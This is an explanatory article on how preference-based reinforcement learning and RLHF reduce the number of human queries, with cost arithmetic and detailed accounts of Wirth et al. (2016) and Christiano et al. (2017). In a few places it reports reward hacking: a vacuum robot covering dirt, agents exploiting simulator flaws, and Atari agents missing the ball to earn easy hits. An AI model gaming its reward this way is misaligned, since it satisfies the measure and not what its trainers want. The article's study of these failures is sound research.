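# Query efficiency in preference-based reinforcement learning: asking people less when simulation is cheap

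## What is preference-based reinforcement learning, and what does it cost?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model, from judgements about which of two behaviours is better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a formula that scores every action, and the agent raises its score by trial and error. In the preference-based version, a person instead picks the better behaviour from each pair, and a program infers from these choices what the person wants. Two groups proposed the idea independently in 2011. A close relative, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is well known from the training of language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses RLHF as the wider term because it also includes numerical scores, corrections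 and written comments.

Preference-based reinforcement learning uses some terms from ordinary reinforcement learning. A state is the situation the agent is in, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. An action is what the agent does next, and a policy is its rule for choosing actions in each state. A rollout is one run of the policy, and it produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

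Writing that reward function is often the hardest part of the job. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, trace the difficulty to four problems. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded when its camera shows no dirt may learn to cover the dirt up, which researchers call reward hacking. The reward often has to both define the goal and guide the agent towards it, and balancing the two is hard. Some outcomes seem to call for an infinite penalty, which breaks the standard algorithms. When several aims compete, the designer has to weigh them against each other without knowing the right weights. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from earlier work on medical treatment, where the designers set the reward for a patient's death at −60. It is hard to justify −60 over −600, yet the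 learned treatment can depend on the choice.

### Why ask for comparisons?

A person could instead demonstrate the task and let the program infer a reward from the demonstration, but this works only for tasks the person can do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of robots with many joints and bodies quite unlike ours, whose behavior people can judge but not easily control. Learners also struggle to outperform their demonstrator. Similarly, for text, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

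The case against plain scoring is less clear-cut. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments on a crowdsourcing site, each with 100 people. Some people gave numbers (the age of a face, the distance between two cities), while others saw the same items in pairs and picked the larger. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could count errors in both groups. Direct comparison had the lower error rate in all seven tasks, but the gap was wide for city distances (17% against 46%) and narrow for rating advertising taglines (29% against 31%). People also finished the comparison version sooner every time, but those timings cover a whole task. If each item appeared in only one pair, the comparison group gave about half as many answers, so its speed advantage per answer would be smaller, and for taglines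 it would reverse.

When people train agents, however, comparisons are not always the fastest feedback to collect. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023), 20 people taught simulated robots, once by rating single clips and once by comparing pairs. They gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, and they found rating less demanding. The agents trained on ratings did as well or better. The ratings had only two levels, so each answer was about as simple as a preference, and a comparison meant watching two clips instead of one. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) likewise reports an eight-person study in which people did not generally find rating difficult. The more solid advantage of comparisons is that they avoid calibration, because two people, or one person at different times, need not agree on what a 7 means. However,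 a comparison cannot show that both options are bad.

### The basic loop

Most current methods repeat four steps.

1. Roll out. The current policy runs and produces trajectories.
2. Ask. The program shows a person two trajectories or segments, and the person says which is better. One such request is a preference query.
3. Fit a reward model. The program adjusts a function that predicts how good a behaviour is, so that its predictions match the answers collected so far.
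4. Improve the policy. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to score well on the reward model, using further rollouts that the person mostly never sees.

Deep reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and a thousand hours is 25 working weeks. Christiano and colleagues call it prohibitively expensive to have a person supply the reward throughout. A reward model saves most of that time because it can score all of the experience after the person has judged a small part of it. The program keeps asking the person for judgements during training because early rollouts show mostly bad behaviour, and because a policy trained for long against a fixed reward model tends to exploit the model's mistakes.

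To fit the reward model, the program needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the total rewards of two behaviours, the probability that the person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}.$$

Suppose the reward model gives clip A a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that the person picks A is about 0.73. That chance is 0.5 when the totals are equal and about 0.95 when the difference is 3. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

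Fitting means choosing the reward model that makes the observed answers most probable. In the example, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. It is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B, so a surprising answer changes the model more. Liu and colleagues point out that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, fitting is logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features. They also stress that comparisons can determine only differences in reward. For example, totals of 102 and 101 give the same predicted answers as totals of 2 and 1.

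The formula underestimates how often people err when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of either answer at 95%.

An answer with two possible outcomes carries at most one bit of information, and usually less. Suppose the learner knows that two clips differ by exactly 1 in reward but considers each equally likely to be the better one. The person picks the better clip 73% of the time, so by a standard information-theory calculation the answer provides about 0.16 bits. If the clips differ by 3, it provides about 0.72 bits. A method designed to ask few questions therefore has to select its pairs carefully.

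Wirth and colleagues sort preference-based methods into three families. Some methods learn a policy directly, for instance by ranking candidate policies according to whose rollouts people prefer. Others learn which action people prefer in each state and build a policy from that. A third family learns a reward (or "utility") function, which can evaluate new trajectories without asking the person again. This makes it possible to use far fewer queries, and the rest of the discussion concerns these reward-learning methods.

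### Adding up the costs

The full cost of training an agent this way is roughly

$$\text{cost} = c_q Q + c_r N + L.$$

$Q$ is the number of preference queries and $c_q$ is the price of each. $N$ is the number of rollouts and $c_r$ is the price of each. $L$ is the value lost because the agent behaved worse than it could have while learning, converted into the same unit as the prices.

Parts of this sum appear in work on bandits, the simplest learning problems, where the learner chooses repeatedly from a fixed set of options. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts with the value lost and adds a fixed penalty for each time the learner looks at a reward. *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) uses the same kind of sum, and notes that the penalty may represent a labelling fee or a user's irritation. Both papers use numerical rewards instead of comparisons, and neither adds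 a penalty for the trial itself.

The human effort needed to collect a preference varies widely. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors took an average of 3 to 5 seconds to compare two short clips. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports an expert evaluation in which comparing groups of behaviours instead of single pairs yielded 86.7% more preferences. Little new effort is needed in chess, where annotated databases already contain millions of expert judgements. One chess project needed 2.12 million preferences for its best results, which would be impractical to collect by asking people one question at a time.

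How much money a method saves by asking fewer questions depends on the cost of rollouts, as some invented but plausible numbers illustrate. At $30 an hour and 4 seconds an answer, 700 answers cost about $23. Running 10,000 rollouts in a simulator costs $1 at a hundredth of a cent each. On a physical robot, the same rollouts cost $5,000, excluding repairs, if each takes a minute and an attendant is paid the same hourly rate. Halving the number of questions therefore saves about half the total bill with the simulator and almost none of it with the robot.

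If $c_r$ and $L$ are close to zero, only $c_q Q$ is left. A learner could minimize this term by making no queries, so the aim is to reach a policy of a stated quality with as few queries as possible. This is the objective behind deep preference learning and the earlier work of Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016). *UBP2* (2026) still starts from a limited query budget and a Bradley–Terry reward model.

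Keeping the other terms gives a different objective, regret minimisation. If the learner asks one question about every pair of rollouts, then over a fixed number of trials all learners use the same number of questions and rollouts. They differ only in $L$, so the aim is to make $L$ small. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) notes that query-saving methods typically assume the learner can run many simulations between questions with little effort, while in its own setting a trial takes as much effort as an answer.

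$L$ is the cumulative regret, the total value lost over all trials during learning, compared with using the best policy throughout. Simple regret is the shortfall of the final policy only. Suppose the best policy is worth 10 points a trial. One learner averages 6 points over 100 trials and ends with a policy worth 9.9, so its cumulative regret is 400 and its simple regret is 0.1. Another averages 9 points over 100 trials and ends with a policy worth 9.5, so its cumulative regret is 100 and its simple regret is 0.5. Which learner is better depends on whether losses during learning matter. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) contrasts a trial on severely ill patients, where every wrong treatment matters, with the testing of a face cream, where only the quality of the product finally sold matters.

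The quality condition in query minimisation is a limit on simple regret, so recent theory treats simple regret separately from regret during learning. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove guarantees for both regret during learning and the last policy, then introduce a second algorithm that picks informative questions in batches to reduce the number of queries.

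### What "cheap simulation" assumes

Dropping the last two terms requires the cheap-simulation assumption that many rollouts can run between queries at negligible cost and without harm. This combines four assumptions, each of which can fail separately.

Rollouts have to be inexpensive. Wirth and colleagues observe that methods that search directly over policies often need so many rollouts that their designers assume a simulator is available. Simulation still uses computing time, so calling it "free" means only that it is inexpensive compared with asking a person.

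Rollouts must also be harmless. An agent in a simulator behaves just as badly at first as one in the real world, but its mistakes do no harm, so $L$ can drop out. A real robot can damage itself or its surroundings. According to the same survey, preference-based methods as of 2017 could not guarantee any limit on how bad their worst behaviour would be.

The simulation also has to resemble the real task, a requirement that the cost expression does not include. Kaufmann and colleagues cite agents that earned high rewards by exploiting flaws in their simulators. Such an agent can have almost no simple regret in simulation and still be useless outside it, however few queries its training took.

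Finally, rollouts must run without a person present. Kaufmann and colleagues regard this as key to practicality, because the agent can keep practising while the person is away, and the person can answer at any time. Some tasks don't allow this. Wirth and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot arm learned to hand a bottle to a person, so every trial needed someone there to take it. The experiment's designers trained a model to predict the quality of a handover from the policy's settings, which let them search for better settings without further handovers.

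## How did Wirth et al. (2016) learn from a few dozen comparisons?

By 2016, several programs had learned simple control tasks from a few dozen comparisons, but they relied on a model of the dynamics (a simulator, or an estimate of how each action changes the state) or on large numbers of rollouts. *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) describes a program that needed no model and about as few comparisons, though it still ran ten rollouts for nearly every comparison.

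### Earlier methods and what they assumed

In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had swarm robotics in mind, a field where they considered simulators too slow and inaccurate to use. In each iteration, the robot performs one trajectory and an expert says whether it is better than the best one so far. The program represents a trajectory by the share of time the robot spent in each of several clusters of sensor and motor readings, and learns a weight for each cluster.

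The program then looks for a trajectory that might turn out much better than the current best. It scores a candidate $\tau$ by its expected utility of selection,

$$\mathrm{EUS}(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_w\left[\max\left(U_w(\tau),\,U_w(\tau^*)\right)\right],$$

where $\tau^*$ is the best trajectory so far, $U_w$ is the total reward under weights $w$, and the average runs over all weights that fit the answers. Suppose two sets of weights are equally plausible and $\tau^*$ is worth 5 under both. A safe candidate is worth 6 under both, so it scores 6. A risky candidate is worth 9 under one set and 2 under the other. Its average value is only 5.5, but if it disappoints the program still has $\tau^*$, so it scores (9 + 5)/2 = 7. The program shows the expert the risky one.

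Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on two simulated tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing doses of a cancer drug, with a simulated teacher in place of the expert. After about 15 answers, APRIL matched a method that had started from an expert's demonstration. It does not strictly need a model of the dynamics, but it has to run each candidate policy to score it. In the cancer task, it averaged the results of 11 trajectories for each candidate. According to the 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues, APRIL's evolutionary search needs many trajectories.

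Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, assumed a simulator because their program had to start the simulation in a state it chose, run two policies from there and show the expert two clips, usually 10 or 20 steps long. The program learned a probability distribution over policies, without a reward model, and favoured policies that behaved like the clips the expert preferred. On the hill-climbing car task, it needed more than 500 randomly generated questions to match 50 carefully selected ones, but on two of the four tasks, selection made little difference.

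Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) needed even fewer answers in *Programming by Feedback*. A simulated teacher answered only twice, on average, before the program could balance a pole on a cart, and about 15 times before it could balance a bicycle. A small humanoid robot learned to reach a target pose, such as a raised hand, after 10 answers in an easier version of the task and 24 in a harder one. These counts leave out a good deal of preparation. For the pole, the program had already estimated the dynamics from 33,000 random transitions (single steps from one state to the next), so the two answers only had to show which of nine regions of the state space were desirable. The program used 1,000 random transitions for the robot and a full simulator for the bicycle.

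In the same paper, Akrour and colleagues made the simulated teacher fallible and gave the program an estimate of how fallible the teacher was. Oddly, the teacher made more mistakes when that estimate was too pessimistic, because the program learned more slowly and kept offering poor trajectories that were hard to tell apart.

### Turning answers into a reward

The program of Wirth and colleagues repeats the basic four-step loop, beginning with the reward estimate.

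For the first step, they assumed that the reward of a state is a weighted sum of features, $r(s)=w^\top\phi(s)$. On a grid of 25 cells, each cell has its own feature. In tasks with continuous states, each feature is a bump (a radial basis function) that peaks at one previously visited state and fades with distance. Adding up the features along a trajectory, with each later step counting 2% less than the one before, gives a vector $\psi(\tau)$. The total reward of the trajectory is then $w^\top\psi(\tau)$, and the $k$-th answer becomes an inequality,

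$$d_k = w^\top\left(\psi(\tau_k^{\text{preferred}})-\psi(\tau_k^{\text{rejected}})\right) > 0.$$

Wirth and colleagues call this preference-based inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning starts from an expert's demonstration and fits reward weights so that the demonstration scores higher than other behaviour. In the preference-based version, the constraints on the weights come from a person's explicit answers about which of two trajectories is better, and neither trajectory has to be good.

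Many different weights can satisfy all the inequalities, some of them only by a hair. To choose among them, Wirth and colleagues tried two approaches. The first is Bayesian. It starts from a bell-shaped prior centred on zero for the weights, and scores each weight vector by how well it explains the $n$ answers:

$$P(\text{answers}\mid w)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}\left[\frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbf{1}(d_k>0)+\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-m d_k}}\right].$$

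The indicator $\mathbf{1}(d_k>0)$ is 1 if the weights agree with the answer and 0 otherwise. The second term is the Bradley–Terry model with an adjustable steepness $m$, and it increases with the margin.

Under the mixture, whether the weights agree with each answer affects their score far more than the margin by which they agree. With ten answers, weights that agree with all ten by tiny margins score about $0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$, while weights that agree with nine by huge margins and contradict the tenth score at most 0.05.

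No simple formula gives the resulting distribution over weights, so the program samples from it, discarding the first 100,000 samples as warm-up and keeping the next 100,000. It then uses either the most likely sample or the average of the samples. In principle, the spread of the samples also shows how uncertain the reward is, but the program does not use it to choose questions.

The second approach is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. It keeps every weight between −1 and 1 and maximises

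$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} c(d_k),\qquad c(x)=\begin{cases}x & \text{if } x>0\\ 2x & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A contradicted answer counts double, but the linear program's solution may still contradict one if this widens the other margins enough. Solving the program took less than 0.1 seconds, while sampling took 80 to 150 seconds.

A few dozen answers can set hundreds of weights (700 in one of the tasks) because each answer affects the weight of every place the two compared trajectories visited. One candidate solution to the linear program gives each feature a weight of 1 if the preferred trajectories, taken together, spent more time near its centre than the rejected ones did, and −1 if they spent less. If these weights contradict none of the answers, they solve the program. They are crude, but they only have to be good enough to improve the policy.

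### Improving the policy in small steps

An estimate based on two or three answers is often badly wrong. If the program trained the policy fully on it, the policy would settle into one way of behaving. Its next ten trajectories would look alike, and the program would learn little from comparing them.

Wirth and colleagues therefore limited how far the policy could move in one iteration. Their algorithm, actor-critic relative entropy policy search, first estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It then looks for a new distribution $p$ over states and actions that solves

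$$\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_p\left[\log\frac{p(s,a)}{q(s,a)}\right]\le\varepsilon,$$

where $q$ is the distribution under the old policy. A further constraint keeps the average features of the visited states the same, since the policy controls actions and cannot pick states at will. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The solution has the form

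$$p(s,a)\propto q(s,a)\,\exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\eta}\right).$$

Here $V(s)$ is a baseline for each state, and $\eta$ is determined by $\varepsilon$. If an action's value is above the baseline, the new policy takes it more often than the old one did. A tighter bound gives a larger $\eta$ and a smaller change in the policy.

If the old policy takes two actions in a state equally often and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, the new policy can take the first action at most 60% of the time, however much better it looks. The limit rises to 70% after a second iteration and 79% after a third. If a later answer shows that the second action was better after all, the policy still tries it often enough to produce trajectories for comparison. More common ways of adding randomness, such as taking a random action some fixed percentage of the time, control this only indirectly, and Wirth and colleagues consider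 them much harder to tune.

These probabilities exist only for state–action pairs the agent has already seen, so the program fits a general policy to them, giving more weight to the better actions. In the continuous tasks, this policy was a Gaussian process, a statistical model with no fixed number of parameters.

### Ten rollouts for each question

The new policy then runs ten times. The program picks the trajectory with the highest predicted reward and asks whether it is better than the best one so far. If so, it becomes the new best. In the first iteration, the program has no reward estimate yet, so it asks two questions about randomly chosen trajectories.

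This rule is simpler than the one in APRIL. In the example above, it would pick the safe candidate, worth 6 on average, over the risky one, worth 5.5. The variety has to come from the policy's randomness.

Wirth and colleagues tested the method on four standard simulated tasks. Gridworld is a small maze-like grid whose cells have similar rewards, which makes the true reward hard to reconstruct. In Bicycle the agent must keep a bicycle upright, and in SwingUp it must swing a pendulum up from below. In Acrobot it must swing a two-part arm up to a target using only the arm's middle joint. A simulated teacher answered every question using the true reward, which the learner never saw. The published number of iterations gives the following totals for the three continuous tasks.

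| Task | Iterations | Comparisons | Rollouts | Environment steps (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 25 | 26 | 250 | 12,500 |
| SwingUp | 40 | 41 | 400 | 24,000 |
| Acrobot | 15 | 16 | 150 | 75,000 |

Bicycle, for example, has 25 iterations with one question each, plus the extra question in the first, which makes 26 comparisons against 250 rollouts.

The teacher never sees most of these rollouts, but the program picks trajectories to ask about from among them and uses every transition to help train the policy. It stores all the transitions and recomputes their rewards whenever the weights change, so even the earliest rollouts stay useful. The 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues describes this as an exception, since most other model-free preference methods could not reuse old experience and needed more of it.

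A model-free program neither receives nor builds a model of the dynamics, so it has to find out what its actions do by trying them, which can take a lot of practice. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) describes model-free methods as requiring extensive and possibly unsafe interaction with the environment. The 24,000 steps on SwingUp are not far from the 33,000 transitions that Akrour and colleagues collected for their pole, although the tasks differ. Dropping the model made the method usable where no simulator exists, but it still needs many rollouts.

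At the invented prices from the earlier cost example, the 26 answers for Bicycle cost 87 cents, and the 250 rollouts cost 2.5 cents in a simulator or $125 on a physical machine. On the machine, running five rollouts per question instead of ten would save over $60, if the agent still learned as well.

These experiments don't show whether it would. Wirth and colleagues kept the numbers at ten and one throughout, because tuning them for each task would have meant much more work for a real expert. The 2017 survey treats the ratio as a setting that designers can adjust according to how hard rollouts are to obtain compared with answers.

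### Results

Wirth and colleagues ran 20 trials on each task except Acrobot, where they ran 10. On Gridworld, the linear program did best and beat the 2014 method of Akrour and colleagues. On Bicycle, the linear program and the averaged Bayesian samples did best, with nearly equal results. On SwingUp, the linear program was the first to reach a plateau at a score of about −1,900. All three versions struggled to get past that score, but the most likely Bayesian sample did so fastest, and the averaged samples did worst. The sampling therefore rarely justified its extra computation, at least with a teacher that made no mistakes.

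Wirth et al. ran only the linear program on Acrobot, for lack of time. Its median score after 15 iterations was −211.3. EPMC, an earlier method by Wirth and Fürnkranz, scored −385.2 under the same setup. EPMC uses each comparison of two trajectories to estimate which individual actions in them were better. The scores appear to be the negative of the number of steps needed to reach the target, with a limit of 500 steps. If so, the new method reached the target in a little over half as many steps as EPMC.

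Wirth and colleagues concluded from these results that elaborate exploration may be unnecessary, and that well-controlled random exploration is enough. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. They did not test it directly by running their own method with a cleverer rule for choosing questions. On Gridworld, they compared their method with one that also differed in how it estimated the reward and improved the policy. For Bicycle, they acknowledge that their setup is not comparable with the earlier one.

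The conclusion can also be consistent with Wilson and colleagues' result on the hill-climbing car, where selected questions were more than ten times as efficient as random ones, because the two studies used randomness differently. Wilson and colleagues' random questions compared policies drawn from the initial distribution, however much the program had learned since. Many of those policies behaved almost identically, so later questions tended to repeat earlier ones. The 2016 method draws random trajectories from the current policy, which improves with each iteration, and then picks the most promising of ten.

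### What the low counts leave out

The most serious omission is a test with people. The simulated teacher ranked every pair by the true reward, so its answers had none of the errors that come from fatigue or changes of mind. Wirth and colleagues expected the Bayesian version to cope with noisy answers, but left testing this to future work. The formula gives some reason to doubt it, because it assigns a wrong answer a probability below $1/(2n)$, which is under 2% with 26 answers. A person who errs in one comparison out of ten would make two or three mistakes in 26 comparisons, and the program would give heavy weight to fitting each one.

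The counts also exclude the answers used for tuning. Wirth and colleagues set the bound $\varepsilon$, the steepness $m$ and the width of the prior by hand, using the preference tasks themselves. This takes no human effort with a simulated teacher, but a person would have had to answer a new set of questions for every setting tried. The total number of answers behind a well-tuned run with 26 comparisons could therefore be several times higher.

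On Acrobot, a random policy rarely reaches the target within 500 steps, and the teacher has no basis for choosing between two trajectories that both fail. Wirth and colleagues therefore also had to help the learner get started, by ensuring that every run produced a preference within the first three iterations. Without that help, some runs would presumably have used more of their questions on ties. Learning from whole trajectories generally has this weakness when success is rare. One way around it is to roll out more trajectories per question, if they take little compute.

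Finally, the method depends on features that someone has to design. Placing bumps at visited states automates part of this, but the designer still chooses the variables that describe a state, and Wirth and colleagues tuned the number and width of the bumps for each task. An angle and a speed are enough to describe a pendulum, but a camera image has thousands of pixels, and the distance between two images is a poor guide to whether they show similar situations. The 2017 survey gives 5 to 40 preferences as typical for toy problems of this kind, and notes that kernel-based features like these scale poorly to high-dimensional spaces. Christiano and colleagues overcame this limit by learning the reward with a neural network, but they needed at least several hundred answers.

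## How did deep preference learning cut the human work?

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used neural networks for both the reward and the policy. Their agents controlled simulated robots with many joints and played Atari games from the screen image. Training them took hundreds or thousands of queries, compared with a few dozen for the 2016 program, but a person had to judge a smaller share of the agent's behaviour.

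On Atari, each agent trained for 50 million steps, or about 926 hours of play at 15 steps a second. Paying a person the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour to score all of it in real time would have cost about $6,700 for one run of one game.

### Three processes at once

Running the basic loop one step at a time makes the person and the computer wait for each other. Christiano and colleagues instead ran three processes at once, so the agent never stopped for an answer. One ran and improved the policy, another sent pairs of clips to a person, and the third refitted the reward model as answers came in. On Atari, the refitting process used only the latest 3,000 answers, so that judgements of early, clumsy play would not outweigh newer ones.

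People can spend more time waiting than answering. In a human experiment in *RIME* (2024), the program paused training whenever it needed answers. Each annotator spent about 5 minutes labelling clips of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, but had to commit about 20 minutes in total.

### Fitting the reward model

For Atari, the reward model is a neural network that takes four successive 84-by-84-pixel screen images and outputs one number. For the robots, it is a much smaller network that takes the robot's observations and actions. In both cases, a clip's total reward is the sum of the network's outputs over the clip's steps, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the totals for two clips into a predicted probability $\hat P$ that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2.

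The person can choose either clip, call a tie, or say that the clips are impossible to compare, in which case the program discards the pair. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss over the remaining answers,

$$\text{loss}=-\sum_{\text{answers}}\Big[\mu_1\log\hat P(1\succ 2)+\mu_2\log\hat P(2\succ 1)\Big].$$

If the person prefers clip 1, then $\mu_1=1$ and $\mu_2=0$, and the loss is the negative-logarithm penalty described earlier. For a tie, both are 0.5, and the loss is smallest when the two clips have equal totals, so a tie also carries information.

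A person's choice between two clips does not show which moments made one better. If the model gave the chosen clip a 73% chance of being preferred, the loss pushes up the predicted reward of every step in that clip with the same strength, 0.27, and pushes down the predicted reward of every step in the other. The network can learn which moments matter only from similar moments in many other clips.

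The loss also assumes a 10% chance that the person answers at random. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, expresses this as replacing $\hat P$ with $0.9\hat P+0.05$. Suppose the model rates clip 1 ten points above clip 2 and the person hits the wrong key. The allowance reduces the penalty from about 10 to about 3, so one slip distorts the model much less. Half of random answers are right by chance, so the allowance corresponds to a 5% error rate. Ibarz and colleagues observed error rates of 5–10% in their human experiments.

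With only a few hundred answers, a neural network can easily memorise them instead of learning what the person wants. Christiano and colleagues set aside about 37% of the answers to check for this, and tightened the limits on the network's weights when it did much worse on those answers than on the ones used for training. They also trained an ensemble of three reward models on different random samples of the answers and averaged the predictions. To choose questions, the program picked the pairs on which the three models disagreed most.

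### When the program asks

The program asks most of its questions early. On the robots, a quarter of the comparisons showed the behaviour of an untrained policy. On Atari, the first 500 did. After that, the rate of questions on Atari fell roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{5\text{ million}}{T+5\text{ million}},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps so far. The rate halves by step 5 million and is down to a tenth by step 45 million. More than half of the remaining questions come in the first quarter of the run. The schedule is a compromise, because the agent needs a decent reward model from the start but keeps reaching situations that the early answers did not cover.

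Each clip lasted 1 to 2 seconds. For Atari, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips total 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the run, which fits the paper's figure of less than 1%. In the conference version's abstract, Christiano and colleagues put the share at about 0.1%, which is too low for these Atari runs.

### Results on robots and games

The first tests used tasks with a known reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to score it. They also removed indirect hints. For example, the standard robot tasks end an episode when the robot falls over, and this alone can teach an agent not to fall.

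On eight simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues compared 700 human answers with 350, 700 and 1,400 answers from an error-free simulated teacher. With 700 answers, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on every task, although training was less stable. With 1,400 simulated answers, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, possibly because the learned reward gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to success, which guides the agent sooner.

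Human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as simulated ones, depending on the task. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where human answers were clearly better. People were instructed to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be useful guidance.

The seven Atari games were harder. With 3,300 answers from a simulated teacher, agents matched or approached ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. They got near that level more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they improved but never reached it. With 5,500 human answers, results were often about as good as with 3,300 simulated ones. The agent trained by people never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) were blunter in DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through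 human feedback*, writing that the system failed to work at all in a couple of games and naming Qbert and Breakout.

On the driving game Enduro, an agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained on the true reward. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes a car, so it rarely scores. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent learned from that.

One of the researchers gave the human answers for two of the robots, Reacher and Cheetah. Each human result also comes from a single run, while the simulated results are averages of five runs on the robots and three on Atari. The success on Ant and the failure on Qbert could therefore be partly due to luck, and the efficiency range for human answers is only a rough estimate.

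Human guidance did less well in the follow-up, in which Ibarz and colleagues combined preferences with expert demonstrations on nine Atari games. Human answers beat simulated ones only on Beamrider and were clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, people favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball, so the agent could sometimes gain by missing the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. Without demonstrations, agents trained on preferences made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, where an untrained agent almost never does anything worth preferring.

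Christiano and colleagues also taught agents three behaviours that had no existing reward function. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 answers, and Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, learned to move forward on one leg from 800. Each took less than an hour of human time. In Enduro, an agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300 answers.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated experience. It also reports that writing a reward function by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip. The evidence for these behaviours is videos, and the researchers gave the feedback themselves, so it is hard to say how well a contractor would have done.

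### Which parts mattered?

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which were necessary. Simulated teachers gave 700 answers on the robot tasks and about 5,500 on Atari.

Asking every question at the start of training made the agents perform much worse. The early answers cover only the behaviour of an untrained policy, so the reward model learns only part of the goal, and the agent then pursues that part. In Pong, agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Someone therefore has to be available at intervals throughout training, even if the total number of answers stays the same. In the human experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, annotators labelled a new batch about every six hours.

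On the robot tasks, the researchers would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results with single frames as with clips.

The ensemble was less valuable. On some tasks, choosing questions by the ensemble's disagreement led to worse performance than choosing them at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement over random choice, and dropped the ensemble because it slowed reward model training. The 2017 paper's test without the ensemble also switched to random questions, so it cannot separate the benefit of averaging three models from the effect of how questions were chosen.

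In one test, the simulated teacher reported the exact total reward of each clip instead of comparing clips, and the reward model learned to predict those totals. Although the totals gave the program more information, they worked much worse than comparisons on the robots, probably because the rewards vary so much in size that the totals are hard to fit. On Atari, where the researchers had limited every reward to between −1 and 1, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

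### When computing costs as much as labour

A footnote in the longer version of the paper gives the cost of both the labour and the computing. A rented machine with one graphics processor cost about $700 a month, and an Atari run took about a day, so the computing for each run cost roughly $25. Giving 5,000 answers took about 5 hours, or $36 at the minimum wage, for a total of $61.

Learning a reward model had reduced the labour from about $6,700 to $36, a factor of 185. Halving the number of answers would save another $18, or 30% of the total, and halving it again would save only $9. A method that needed no answers would still cost $25, so fewer queries could cut the total by at most about 60%. Christiano and colleagues therefore concluded that further savings in queries were already bringing diminishing returns.

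The same paper says that interaction with the environment is often "radically cheaper" than interaction with people. This is consistent with the similar totals because it concerns the price per hour. At $25 for 926 hours, simulated play costs less than 3 cents an hour, and a person costs about 270 times as much. But the agent needs about 185 hours of play for every hour of human labour, so the large $N$ in the cost formula offsets the small $c_r$, and the two totals end up close.

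Scores for the 2017 method, which Ibarz and colleagues list for six games, show a different kind of diminishing return.

| Game | Score with 3,300 answers | Score with 5,500 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 |
| Qbert | 5,000 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 |

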